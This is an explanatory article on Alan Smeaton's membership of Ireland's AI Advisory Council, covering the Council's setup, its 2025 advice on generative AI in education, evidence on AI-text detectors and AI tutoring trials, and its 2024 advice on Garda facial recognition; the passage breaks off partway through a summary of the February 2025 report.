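# Alan Smeaton's role on Ireland's AI Advisory Council

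## What was the AI Advisory Council, and why was Alan Smeaton on it?

The AI Advisory Council was a body of volunteer experts that began advising the Irish government on artificial intelligence policy in January 2024. Alan Smeaton, then professor of computing at Dublin City University (DCU) and now emeritus, was one of its 14 founding members. He chaired the group that drafted the Council's February 2025 paper on AI in education. In August 2026, when he was no longer a member, the minister appointed him to the board of the AI Office of Ireland, the state body that coordinates how Ireland applies European AI law.

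### From a strategy to a first meeting

The Council came out of *AI – Here for Good*, the national AI strategy that the government agreed in June 2021. The strategy's first strand, on public trust, aimed for people in Ireland to see AI as a force for good in society. Patricia Scanlon became Ireland's AI Ambassador in 2022. She is a speech-recognition engineer who had worked at Bell Labs and IBM and had founded SoapBox Labs, which made voice technology for children. In July 2023 the government noted a progress report on the strategy. The report proposed a council that would build on Scanlon's mandate and that she would chair.

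Since 2021, ChatGPT had made generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns in its training data, available to anyone with a browser. The European Union was also negotiating the EU AI Act, a regulation that became law in 2024 and sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI. Both subjects came up on 12 October 2023, when Dara Calleary, the minister of state responsible for digital affairs, explained his plans to the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament. In that debate, which the Oireachtas published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), one deputy worried that sensitive material typed into a chatbot could leak, and asked whether the public service had any rules on this. Calleary replied that officials were working on some.

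By then, several hundred people had already applied. The Department of Enterprise's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023) had asked for people from academia, business, law, security, the social sciences, economics and civil society. Applicants had until 4 September to send a one-page CV and a letter of no more than 600 words. Calleary had told RTÉ, the national broadcaster, that he wanted the Council running by the autumn because the negotiations over the European law were coming to a key phase.

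He missed that date. The Council first met on 17 January 2024. Three weeks later, The Irish Times' *'I'm a realist' when it comes to harnessing the power of artificial intelligence* (2024), an interview with Scanlon about the Council, described the Act as nearing the end of its passage, so the Council was unlikely to influence its text. The department had expected the Council to have seven to nine members, including the chair, but Calleary appointed 14.

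### What the Council could do

The Council had three functions. It answered specific government requests for advice on AI. It also advised on subjects it chose, under a workplan its members drew up, but was supposed to avoid duplicating policies that departments were already carrying out. Its members were also to explain AI to the public through interviews and events. Scanlon told The Irish Times that she expected the Council to take up issues its members thought important and to help departments and agencies that needed expertise.

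The Council still had work to do on the public part of its job. In February 2025, more than a year after its first meeting, a deputy told the Dáil that it had been set up the previous month. Niamh Smyth, by then minister of state, gave the right date in her reply and said the members' work was "completely voluntary" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Council members received no pay, only travel and subsistence expenses. The Council had to meet formally only three times a year, and the Department of Enterprise told applicants to expect 5 to 15 days' work annually. For 14 people that comes to between 70 and 210 days a year, at most about the working year of one full-time official. The department supplied the secretariat, but the members had to produce the papers. These limits matter when judging the Council's output, because its papers are short documents by busy people and it was not set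 up to run large studies.

### How a piece of advice reached a minister

Most of the drafting happened in subgroups. Under the chair's guidance, two or more members could prepare a paper on a particular issue, or commission one with outsiders, and then bring it to the full Council. The AI Advisory Council's *Advice to Government* (2024) shows this procedure most clearly. It concerns the use of facial recognition technology by An Garda Síochána, the national police service. This software compares images of faces to judge whether they show the same person. On the opening page, the Council states that a subgroup prepared the paper and the Council then approved it, and lists the members of both. Smeaton is listed as a member of the Council but not of the subgroup.

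The AI Advisory Council's paper *AI and Education* (February 2025) came from a different subgroup, which Smeaton chaired. Three people served on both subgroups.

| Founding member | Position in January 2024 | Facial recognition subgroup | Education subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia Scanlon (Council chair) | Founder and executive chair, SoapBox Labs | Member | – |
| Deirdre Ahern | Professor of law, Trinity College Dublin | Chair | Member |
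| Abeba Birhane | Senior adviser on AI accountability, Mozilla Foundation | Member | Member |
| Bernard Harbor | Former head of communications, Fórsa trade union | – | – |
| Stephen Kinsella | Professor of economics, University of Limerick | – | – |
| Susan Leavy | Assistant professor, University College Dublin | Member | Member |
| Seán Mullaney | Chief technology officer, Algolia | – | – |
| Ronan Murphy | Founder, Smarttech247 (cybersecurity) | Member | – |
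| Barry O'Sullivan | Academic in AI and constraint programming | – | Member |
| Emma Redmond | Associate general counsel, OpenAI | – | – |
| Bronagh Riordan | Head of data and analytics, Primark | – | Member |
| Sasha Rubel | Head of AI public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Amazon Web Services | – | – |
| Barry Scannell | Technology lawyer, William Fry | Member | – |
| Alan Smeaton | Professor of computing, DCU | – | Chair |

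The Council sent its finished advice either to the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment, a group of senior ministers, or to an individual minister who had asked for it. In February 2025, the Irish Government announced that a set of the Council's advice had also gone to the Taoiseach, the prime minister. In responses accompanying the announcement, Peter Burke, the minister for enterprise, promised to ensure that government considered the members' views, and Smyth promised "full consideration". Neither promised to adopt any of the advice, and they had no obligation to do so.

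The facial recognition paper is dated June 2024, but in January 2025 The Irish Times' *AI advisory group warns of potential for mass surveillance* (2025) described it as an unpublished document that government had recently received. It is evidently the same paper, since the article quotes a sentence about "mission creep" that appears in it word for word. The dates don't show whether the Council took months to hand the paper over or ministers had had it since the summer. Either way, the public could not read the Council's view on a contested police power for about seven months after the date on the paper.

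The membership changed during this period. In September 2024 the Department of Enterprise issued a second *Call for Expressions of Interest* for two vacancies, one for an expert in the economics of AI and one for someone with AI engineering experience in start-ups, smaller companies or Irish-owned firms. Kinsella and Mullaney had left by the November update of the Irish Government's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. Three people joined, one more than the department had advertised for, bringing the total to 15. They were Jonathan Ruane, who lectured in economics and management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two founders of AI companies, Sean Blanchfield and Luca Marchesotti. Smeaton stayed on, and the Council's initial term ran for two years from January 2024.

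### Whom the members spoke for

Calleary told the Dáil in October 2023 that the Council would be a source of expert advice, not a consultative or representative forum, so members would sit as individuals and not on behalf of an employer or other organisation. In a written reply the same day, he also promised that the Council's expertise would include experience from the perspective of workers (Oireachtas record, 2023). Harbor's appointment shows how he reconciled these commitments. Harbor had supervised the research behind the trade union Fórsa's policy on automation and brought that experience to the Council, but the union did not have a seat.

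The same rule covered Redmond of OpenAI and Rubel of Amazon Web Services. The Business Post's *Open AI, Amazon, and legal execs to sit on state's new AI taskforce* opens by calling them "representatives" of the two companies. That was wrong under the Council's terms, but it was understandable. Both women still drew their salaries from those companies, and Rubel's job at Amazon was public policy on AI, the subject on which the Council advised. The Department of Enterprise's call included no procedure for declaring an interest or standing aside from a paper. However, as the table shows, neither woman helped draft the papers on policing or education, though both belonged to the Council in whose name those papers were issued.

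The objection appeared in print in March 2025, over a different paper, on AI and the creative industries. In *Will Ireland be Big Tech's Lapdog Yet Again?*, Kris Shrishak (2025), a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, attacked the AI Advisory Council's recommendation of collective licensing, which would give AI companies easier access to creative works in return for paying the rights holders. He thought this would serve a few AI companies and not the artists. He suggested that the advice might have been different if the AI Advisory Council, which had an OpenAI lawyer among its members, had asked people from the creative sector. He wanted the government to create a separate advisory forum in law, with places for artists, trade unionists, teachers and human rights experts.

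Neither the Council nor the department seems to have replied publicly to Shrishak. Some of what he wrote is open to question, since he offered no evidence that Redmond had shaped the paper, and one member did have a background in the creative industries. Scannell had been director of legal affairs at the Irish Music Rights Organisation. Shrishak's criticism of the Council's design is stronger. Calleary had deliberately set up a body whose members did not represent any group, so the people with most to lose from a piece of advice had no guaranteed seat. Ministers could fairly say that the Council was only ever meant to supplement their usual consultations with employers, unions and advocacy groups, but that defence works only if they actually consulted those groups on the subject in question.

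### What Smeaton brought

Much of Smeaton's research has been about how to find things in large collections of recorded material. According to the DCU Water Institute's *Principal Investigators*, he began by applying programs that process human language to information retrieval, the field behind search engines. He then moved from text to images, audio and video. Video is harder to search than text because a program must first work out what the pictures show. Smeaton was a founding coordinator of TRECVid, an annual international evaluation in which research groups test their systems for analysing digital video. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made him a fellow for this line of work, according to the Science Foundation Ireland notice *Irish professor named as fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*.

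He also worked on lifelogging, in which people use wearable cameras and other sensors to keep a continuous record of their days, and on educational analytics, the study of the data that students generate as they learn. According to the Royal Irish Academy's *Alan F. Smeaton MRIA*, he has applied his research in areas including memory impairment, such as dementia, and has more than 600 publications.

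He had spent most of his career at DCU, where he became a full professor in 1997 and later served as head of school and dean. He was also the founding director there of Insight, a large, publicly funded research centre for data analytics, and led a team of over eighty researchers. He told the Irish Research Council (2018) that he had stepped down as director at the end of 2017. By then he was also on the council's twelve-member board and, as the Royal Irish Academy's *Alan Francis Smeaton* notes, had sat since 2015 on the scientific committee of COST, a European programme that funds cooperation between researchers. These public appointments dealt with research and its funding, which is quite different from advising a government on how schools or police should use a technology. He was also used to talking to the public, and in his CV, Smeaton (2020) listed interviews on deepfakes, which are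 convincing fake images or recordings made with AI, for Irish radio and the Franco-German television channel ARTE.

The Department of Enterprise's announcement of the first meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*, included a short biography of each member. Smeaton's listed computer vision, machine learning, wearables, lifelogging and educational analytics, along with his part in founding Insight, his membership of the Royal Irish Academy and his gold medal from the Academy. It also described him as active in public engagement and the media, and as experienced in giving scientific advice to government, though it gave no example. It did not mention information retrieval or TRECVid, the work he was best known for among engineers.

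The department did not explain in its announcement why it had picked these 14 people from several hundred. Smeaton clearly met the published criteria, which were expertise in one of the listed fields and experience of working in Ireland's policy context. His background alone does not explain his appointment, because others with similar backgrounds also met the criteria. Insight's *Profs O'Sullivan, Leavy and Smeaton appointed to AI Advisory Council* (2024) was a notice about three of the centre's researchers, who made up more than a fifth of the Council.

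Smeaton's was the only founding member's biography to mention educational analytics. His home page also lists a principal fellowship of AdvanceHE, a body concerned with university teaching, which he received in 2021 and which the department did not mention. This background would make him a natural choice to lead the Council's work on schools and universities, though neither he nor Scanlon appears to have said publicly that this was why he got the job.

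## What did Smeaton's subgroup advise on AI in education?

Smeaton's subgroup advised the government to publish national guidelines on generative AI for schools and colleges, train teachers to use it and make sure that every teacher and student had free access to it. The six members made these recommendations in *AI and Education*, a paper of about five pages that the AI Advisory Council issued in February 2025. The paper covered only generative AI, at every level from primary school to university. The subgroup said it chose this focus because teachers and students were already using generative AI, its developers had not designed it with young people in mind, and it was having the biggest immediate effect on education.

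The subgroup described some confusion in the education system. Some teachers had banned generative AI while others, "sometimes within earshot", were building lessons around it. Some universities had agreed policies and others left the decision to each lecturer. The subgroup blamed the lack of national guidelines, which left students and parents unsure what teachers expected. It gave no survey results or other figures on how widespread the problem was.

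The members thought generative AI could help teachers plan lessons and could give students explanations, quick feedback and support with disabilities. But they wanted schools to use it only where the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and they advised more care in history than in creative writing because facts matter more in history. They also saw "no guarantee" that the technology would last.

### Principles and recommendations

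The Council backed three principles. AI tools for students should be private, secure and free for everyone in education. Nobody should train AI models on data from classroom use. All teachers and learners should be able to use the tools, whatever their needs. The subgroup reasoned that the ban on training would remove any risk of leaks. The ban would stop a model from learning a student's essay and repeating it later, but a hacker could still steal the essay from a supplier that stores it.

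The subgroup then made four recommendations to government:

1. Publish coordinated guidelines for each level of education, with principles and examples of use, and update them quickly as the technology changes.
2. Lead the development of AI literacy training for educators, who would then pass on what they had learned.
3. Set up a system for equal access to generative AI tools, dealing with both their cost and their poor support for Irish.
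4. Once the guidelines are out, hold a national conversation with teachers, parents, students, unions and technology companies, and evaluate how students' use of AI affects education.

The order matters. Under this plan, teachers, parents and students would join the conversation only after officials had published the rules.

The third recommendation combines the cost of AI tools with their poor Irish, two problems that need different remedies. Gaelscoileanna, the schools that teach through Irish, could either use tools that handled the language badly or do without. The government can solve the cost problem by paying for licences. To improve the tools' Irish, developers need to find more Irish text and people to check the results, and the subgroup did not say who would do this or what it would cost. Its own ban on training would also stop developers from using conversations between the tools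 and pupils in these schools as a source of Irish text.

### National rules and local freedom

Several public bodies were already writing guidelines, including the Department of Education and the Higher Education Authority, which oversees universities and colleges. The subgroup told them not to contradict one another. But it also wrote that every school or college should be free to set its own policy, even if this led to "varying or even conflicting guidelines". This is odd, because the same paper blames the confusion on differing local approaches.

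The two positions can fit together if national guidelines settle some questions and leave the rest to schools. For example, the government could decide how to protect students' data and how students should declare their use of AI, while a history teacher decides whether to allow it for a particular essay. The interim guidelines for the public service, which the subgroup cited, similarly set common principles and left the details to local decisions. But the subgroup never said which questions the government should decide and which it should leave to schools. Coursework that counts towards the Leaving Certificate, the state examination at the end of secondary school, needs the same rule everywhere to be fair, because students all over the country compete for grades.

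In TeachNet's *Unpacking the Irish AI Advisory Council Report*, Patrick Hickey, a secondary teacher and assistant principal in County Cork, welcomed all four recommendations but called the paper a broad framework that lacked the practical detail teachers urgently needed. Teachers at his training sessions kept asking him how students should reference AI-generated content, where acceptable help became plagiarism, and what to do when only some students could afford the best tools. He wanted the government to act quickly because new forms of Leaving Certificate assessment were due in September 2025.

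Hickey did not promote a particular policy, but he provided AI training and so had an interest in schools wanting more of it. His complaint about speed was a matter for the government, since the Council could only advise. His complaint about detail is also a fair criticism of the subgroup. Volunteers with a few days a year could not write a manual for every classroom, but they could have proposed a one-paragraph rule on citing chatbots. Teachers had to wait for official guidance, which came later.

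### Can software detect AI-written work?

The subgroup also claimed that methods of detecting AI-written work "do not and will not work", which the Irish Examiner reported under the headline *AI plagiarism detection ‘will not work’ in education, experts warn Government*. The subgroup's paper cites no evidence for the claim. Smeaton had given some evidence three months earlier in an article setting out his own views, Insight Centre's *AI is coming to the classroom* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had tried to build a detector and given up after it identified only 26% of AI text.

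The false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags, matters just as much. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives a rate of 9% on the company's test set. If a lecturer received 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, the detector would flag about 5 of those 20 and miss the other 15. It would also wrongly flag about 7 of the 80 human-written essays, so more than half of the students it flagged would be innocent. OpenAI had warned users not to base decisions mainly on the tool, and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

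Commercial detectors have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of the same passages. Each wrongly flagged less than 3% of the human text in every genre, from novels to restaurant reviews. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%.

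The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, against newer AI models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught at least 99% of the text that AI wrote from a simple prompt. When the researchers gave the AI five samples of an author's work to imitate, the products missed between 10% and 18% of the resulting text.

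Most of these passages came from professional writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) provides evidence closer to the classroom, from tests of GPTZero and Pangram on real application essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates, though these rose when verdicts of "mixed" human and AI writing also counted as flags. Because applicants submitted several essays, each applicant was more likely to be falsely flagged than any single essay was. Students face the same problem. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 30 honest essays has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

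A school's choice of detector therefore matters a great deal, especially for students writing in a second language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. One detector wrongly flagged almost none of the manuscripts as AI-written, while another flagged all of them. The test did not include the three commercial products.

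Students can also edit what AI writes, or ask AI to edit what they write. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, although people had supplied the ideas. The researchers call this light editing, but their prompt allowed the model to rewrite freely, so text with only its grammar corrected might be flagged less often. When they put all the AI-rewritten text through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing, the two detectors caught less than 4% of it.

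Applied to the same 100 essays, the rates from OpenAI, Epoch AI and, for the disguised text, Karr's team give these results:

| Detector and type of AI text | AI-written essays caught, out of 20 | Human essays wrongly flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's withdrawn detector, 2023 | 5 | 7 |
| Pangram, simple prompt | 20 | 0 |
| Originality.ai, simple prompt | 20 | 3 |
| Pangram, imitation of an author | 18 | 0 |
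| Originality.ai, imitation of an author | 16 | 3 |
| Pangram, disguised by a humanizer | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The subgroup was wrong to rule out detection altogether, because the best detectors now catch nearly everything that a student copies unchanged from a chatbot. But it was right that schools cannot rely on them to police cheating, since a determined cheat can evade them while a student who used AI to polish an honest draft gets flagged. This may change too. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram withstood a different humanizer, and they expect an arms race between detectors and humanizers.

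The subgroup then argued that because detection fails, teachers should build AI into their teaching. That does not follow, because a college could instead have students write under supervision, without a computer. Smeaton had already discussed this option, but the subgroup did not.

### Smeaton's own case for AI in teaching

In his Insight article, Smeaton rejected traditional written exams because they disadvantage some students and don't resemble anything people do in their careers. He wanted students to build a chatbot for their course, debate with it, grade it and improve it. This would teach them to compare sources and question answers, whereas in the usual lecture or textbook they are just told what is true. He also described systems that could turn course material into speech or sign language, or simplify it for students who found it hard to read.

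As evidence of what students wanted, Smeaton mentioned a trial with 142 undergraduates at DCU. His fuller account, *Student Use of an LLM*, gives the number as 143. They were business and marketing students taking a data analytics module in early 2024. Smeaton gave them a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and each week he added the new slides, readings and lecture transcripts to its training. The students could use it anonymously, and he told them to check its answers against the course materials.

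The students asked 2,787 questions, 730 of them in the 24 hours before the final exam. Smeaton reported that all 700 answers in a sample were correct according to the course materials. These results are good for a chatbot built on an already dated model, and they show demand for help when no lecturer is available. They don't show that anyone learned more, because Smeaton had no comparison group and could not link the anonymous students' use of the chatbot to their grades. He also thought that setting the model's "temperature" to zero had practically eliminated false answers, but that setting removes randomness from a model's replies, and a model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

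The account appeared in a University College Cork collection of AI teaching projects. The Council's paper recommends the collection as an example of innovation but does not mention that the subgroup's chair had contributed to it.

In his article, Smeaton suggested that Ireland pay for shared national cloud hosting through which institutions could use AI models. His example was the University of Michigan, which gave staff and students access to several models through a private cloud and so, he wrote, kept their data from big technology companies. He admitted that he did not know who could run such a service. It could have met the Council's demand for private, secure and free tools, and including it would have made the subgroup's paper more concrete. The subgroup left the idea out and asked government only for "a system".

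The subgroup's paper is also more guarded than Smeaton's article. He ended the article by telling schools and colleges that it was "time to design it in", while the subgroup doubted whether generative AI would last, though his enthusiasm had limits too. The Irish Times' *Students’ complicated relationship with AI* (2025) contrasted three Trinity College lecturers, who felt a responsibility to resist AI, with Smeaton, who wanted a more nuanced approach.

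The Council credits the whole subgroup with drafting the paper and does not say who wrote which part, so it is unclear how much of it is Smeaton's. As chair, he led the work and shares responsibility for the result. He may well have supplied the claim about detectors, which appeared in his article first, but any of the other five members could have held the same view, since OpenAI's failure was public knowledge. The paper leaves out the hosting proposal and is cooler in tone than his article, which suggests that it was a compromise among six people, or at least that Smeaton did not simply copy in his own opinions.

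### Would wider access help students learn?

The subgroup acknowledged that nobody yet fully understood how generative AI affected learning, but it still wanted free tools for every student. Two randomised trials of AI tutors in classes, published in 2026, had opposite results.

Google and the organisation Fab AI tested Google's own product, Gemini, in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. According to their paper *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes, chosen at random within each school and year group, used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

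The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google had an interest in a good result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and paid an outside firm to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took the final test.

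The second trial took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The provost asked for the study before offering the university's AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in total (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*). The assistant used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and drew on materials the instructor selected.

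In courses where the researchers could compare sections, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and other activities on the course website.

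The assistant alone probably did not cause this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If that share also held in the same-course sections, and the whole loss came from the users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, which is not credible. Perhaps instructors changed how they taught, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, in which it guides students towards an answer. The others left it giving answers directly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring does harm, but it does show that a university can provide a tutor that most students never use.

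Other research is more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit from tools that instructors designed for their own classes. Some of the tools coached students through a problem without giving the answer.

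This evidence gives more support to the subgroup's recommendation on teacher training than to its recommendation on free access. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the tutor, and 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers had requested. In Maryland, students mostly had to decide for themselves whether and how to use the assistant. Smeaton's DCU chatbot was more like the Maryland assistant, since it also used course materials to answer questions whenever students chose to ask. However, his students seem to have used it far more than the Maryland students used theirs.

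Free tools for every student would satisfy the Council's principle of equal access, but students may not benefit equally, and the gap between strong and weak students could widen. In Sierra Leone, the students who were already good at mathematics gained most. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their families to go to college.

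## What did the Council advise on facial recognition and other subjects, and what was Smeaton's part?

A six-person subgroup chaired by Deirdre Ahern drafted the Council's June 2024 paper on facial recognition technology (FRT). Smeaton was not in the subgroup, but he was a member of the Council, which approved the paper. No statement by him on police use of the technology has been found in the paper or in press reports on it. His absence from the subgroup is a little surprising, since his research on searching video is closer to this subject than to AI in schools.

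The Council advised the government not to buy or deploy facial recognition technology until independent experts had evaluated it in real conditions relevant to Irish policing. It did not ask for a ban, and it accepted that the technology could speed up investigations and help to find missing people.

### Why police searches are harder than passport checks

At a passport kiosk, the software compares one face with one photograph, and the traveller stands still in good light. The gardaí wanted to use FRT for a different task, which The Irish Times described as scanning and matching faces in CCTV footage. A CCTV image may be dark, blurred or taken from above, and the person in it is not cooperating. The software may also have to compare that image with thousands of others, and each comparison adds a chance of error.

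The gardaí had cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which one algorithm was 99% accurate. Ahern's subgroup replied that NIST had compared mugshots with other mugshots, and that a single average hides differences between groups of people. It illustrated the second point with Croke Park, a Dublin stadium that holds 82,300 people.

Suppose the software compares one suspect's photograph with every face in the stadium, and the suspect is not there. Every match is then false. The expected number of matches is the size of the crowd multiplied by the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. The AI Advisory Council used these rates from NIST:

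- European men aged 20 to 35: 82,300 × 0.00012 = about 10 false matches
- West African women: 82,300 × 0.00710 = about 584 false matches

The calculation works only if the same rate applies to every comparison, so its two figures are for a stadium full of European men and one full of West African women. It also assumes a single suspect. With a list of 1,000 suspects, the software would make 1,000 times as many comparisons, and the higher figure would rise to about 584,000.

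The software gets 99.988% of these comparisons right for the men and 99.29% for the women. Both groups would pass a 99% test, yet the software makes 59 times as many errors with the women. The subgroup did not explain what the gardaí's 99% measured. If it was the share of genuine matches that the software found, it does not measure false matches.

The false match rate also depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, shows this effect in software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images. The last four columns give the share of searches that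 returned a false match when the volunteer was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

The Council was right about averages. At a threshold of 0.80, British police could truthfully have called this software 99% accurate, even though almost one in ten searches for Black women produced a false match, compared with hardly any searches for white people.

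But its stadium figures are a poor guide to how many false matches the police should expect. At a rate of 0.00710, one search against the roughly 30,000 photographs of Black women in the laboratory's database would return about 213 false matches. But at the 0.80 threshold, nine in ten searches for Black women returned no false matches from the whole database. The software and photographs were different, so this comparison is rough. The subgroup did not give the threshold behind its rates, but it was probably much looser than the one police would use for a large search.

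### Had anyone tested FRT in real conditions?

The subgroup ended its paper by claiming that no independent study had evaluated FRT in real-world conditions and in uses such as body cameras and CCTV. That claim was too broad, because the National Physical Laboratory had published a street test more than a year earlier.

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested live FRT, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. He used footage from five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. In each city, volunteers walked through the crowds past the police cameras. There were 405 of them, most from agencies that supply film extras. The laboratory later ran the footage through the software, which recognised the volunteers on 89% of their passes at the default threshold. Mansfield estimated that with a watchlist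 of 10,000 photographs, about one in 6,000 people not on it would set off a false alert. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, funded the work through London's Metropolitan Police, but the laboratory did the analysis.

Seven volunteers set off false alerts at the default threshold. None of them was white, although white people made 45% of the passes. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but seven people are too few to rule out a difference. At the loosest threshold he tried, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were Black, and the difference between groups was statistically significant.

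The Council's claim is better supported for the kind of search the gardaí had in mind. Mansfield also tested retrospective FRT, in which police search a database after an event to identify an unknown person in an image. The software put the right person first every time. However, the images were selfies or photographs taken by the test staff, who generally retook blurred ones, and none came from CCTV or a body camera. The perfect score also covers only people who were in the database. If a suspect is missing from it, a search without a threshold still returns a list of lookalikes. Mansfield warned that poorer images might give worse results and suggested testing them. British police left this warning out of their online summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), which reported no demographic variation in retrospective searches.

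Later tests have not closed this gap. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covered the software for Britain's new national matching service. The software made no errors across a range of thresholds, but the laboratory had reused the good photographs from 2022. It also used the 2022 dataset for its March 2026 test of a live system, Corsight's Apollo 4 (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). NIST's newest results still show differences between demographic groups, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

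Live facial recognition can produce very few false alerts. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. They made no arrests directly from the technology, and those totals do not measure how many wanted people the system missed.

The Council's demand for a test on realistic Irish images therefore still makes sense. Researchers could adapt the British method for it by filming volunteers on ordinary CCTV and body cameras, then searching for them in a police database.

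### Would a human check catch the errors?

Police forces usually promise that an officer will check each match before anyone acts on it. The Council warned against relying on this check because an officer who sees the software's suggestion may be inclined to agree with it. Checking is also hard because the software picks out the most similar faces in the database, so even a wrong candidate will often look right.

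The subgroup mentioned studies that supported its warning but did not name any. It wrote in the executive summary that studies had shown that human checks do not reduce the risks, but in the body of the paper it wrote only that such checks "may introduce challenges". The National Physical Laboratory left human checks out of its tests.

Evidence has since come from Britain, where the Home Office relies on specially trained operators, not the algorithm, to make the decisions. In its summary of the 2025 test, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office reported that police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from the software's bias. It nevertheless asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

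The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on an article in The Guardian, some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them. Officers also searched with blurred images and images containing several faces. The inspectors found inappropriate action in only a small number of cases, so human checks may still stop many errors, but the Council was right that those checks are not a sufficient safeguard.

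### Laws, procurement and audits

If the government went ahead, the Council wanted an act of parliament to define what the gardaí could use FRT for and which photographs they could search. It complained of "an unfortunate level of opacity" about where those photographs would come from. The Council said detailed rules should go into secondary legislation, which is legally binding, rather than a code of practice. It also said suitably trained judges should decide on applications to deploy FRT and on claims for redress.

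The Council also called for a fundamental rights impact assessment before the state bought a system. The assessment would identify threats to rights such as privacy, free assembly and a fair trial, and find ways to reduce them. It said suppliers should explain what data they used to train their software, show that they had obtained it lawfully and provide independent reports on bias. After the purchase, it said, independent auditors should regularly check how the gardaí used the system.

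Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The audits matter because police can later change how they use the software, which a test before purchase cannot prevent.

The Council did not specify how accurate the software had to be or how large a difference between groups it would accept. It left that judgement to a proposed group of independent Irish experts, who could easily disagree without a standard set in advance. For example, some might pass the British software at a threshold of 0.85, where it finds 97.4% of people, while others might fail it because all its false matches involved Black or Asian people.

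### The February 2025 report

On 21 February 2025 the AI Advisory Council published a broader report, *Helping to Shape Ireland's AI Future*. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, in *Ireland's AI Advisory Council Report to Government* (2025), presented it as the main document and the papers on FRT, education and the creative sector as supplements. It had six parts:

- **Skills and work.** The Council was confident that AI would change which skills employers wanted, but did not know whether it would reduce the total demand for workers. It asked for an "AI Observatory" to publish real-time data on jobs, skills, investment and public attitudes.
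- **Businesses.** It recommended a campus for AI start-ups, faster funding decisions with help from outside experts, and an Irish AI Office to coordinate policy across departments.
- **Education.** It repeated the four recommendations from Smeaton's subgroup in shorter form.
- **Infrastructure and data.** It proposed an "AI Energy Council" to speed up clean power and grid connections for data centres. It also wanted European law to let the state share valuable public data preferentially with AI firms based in, or doing significant research in, Ireland or the EU.
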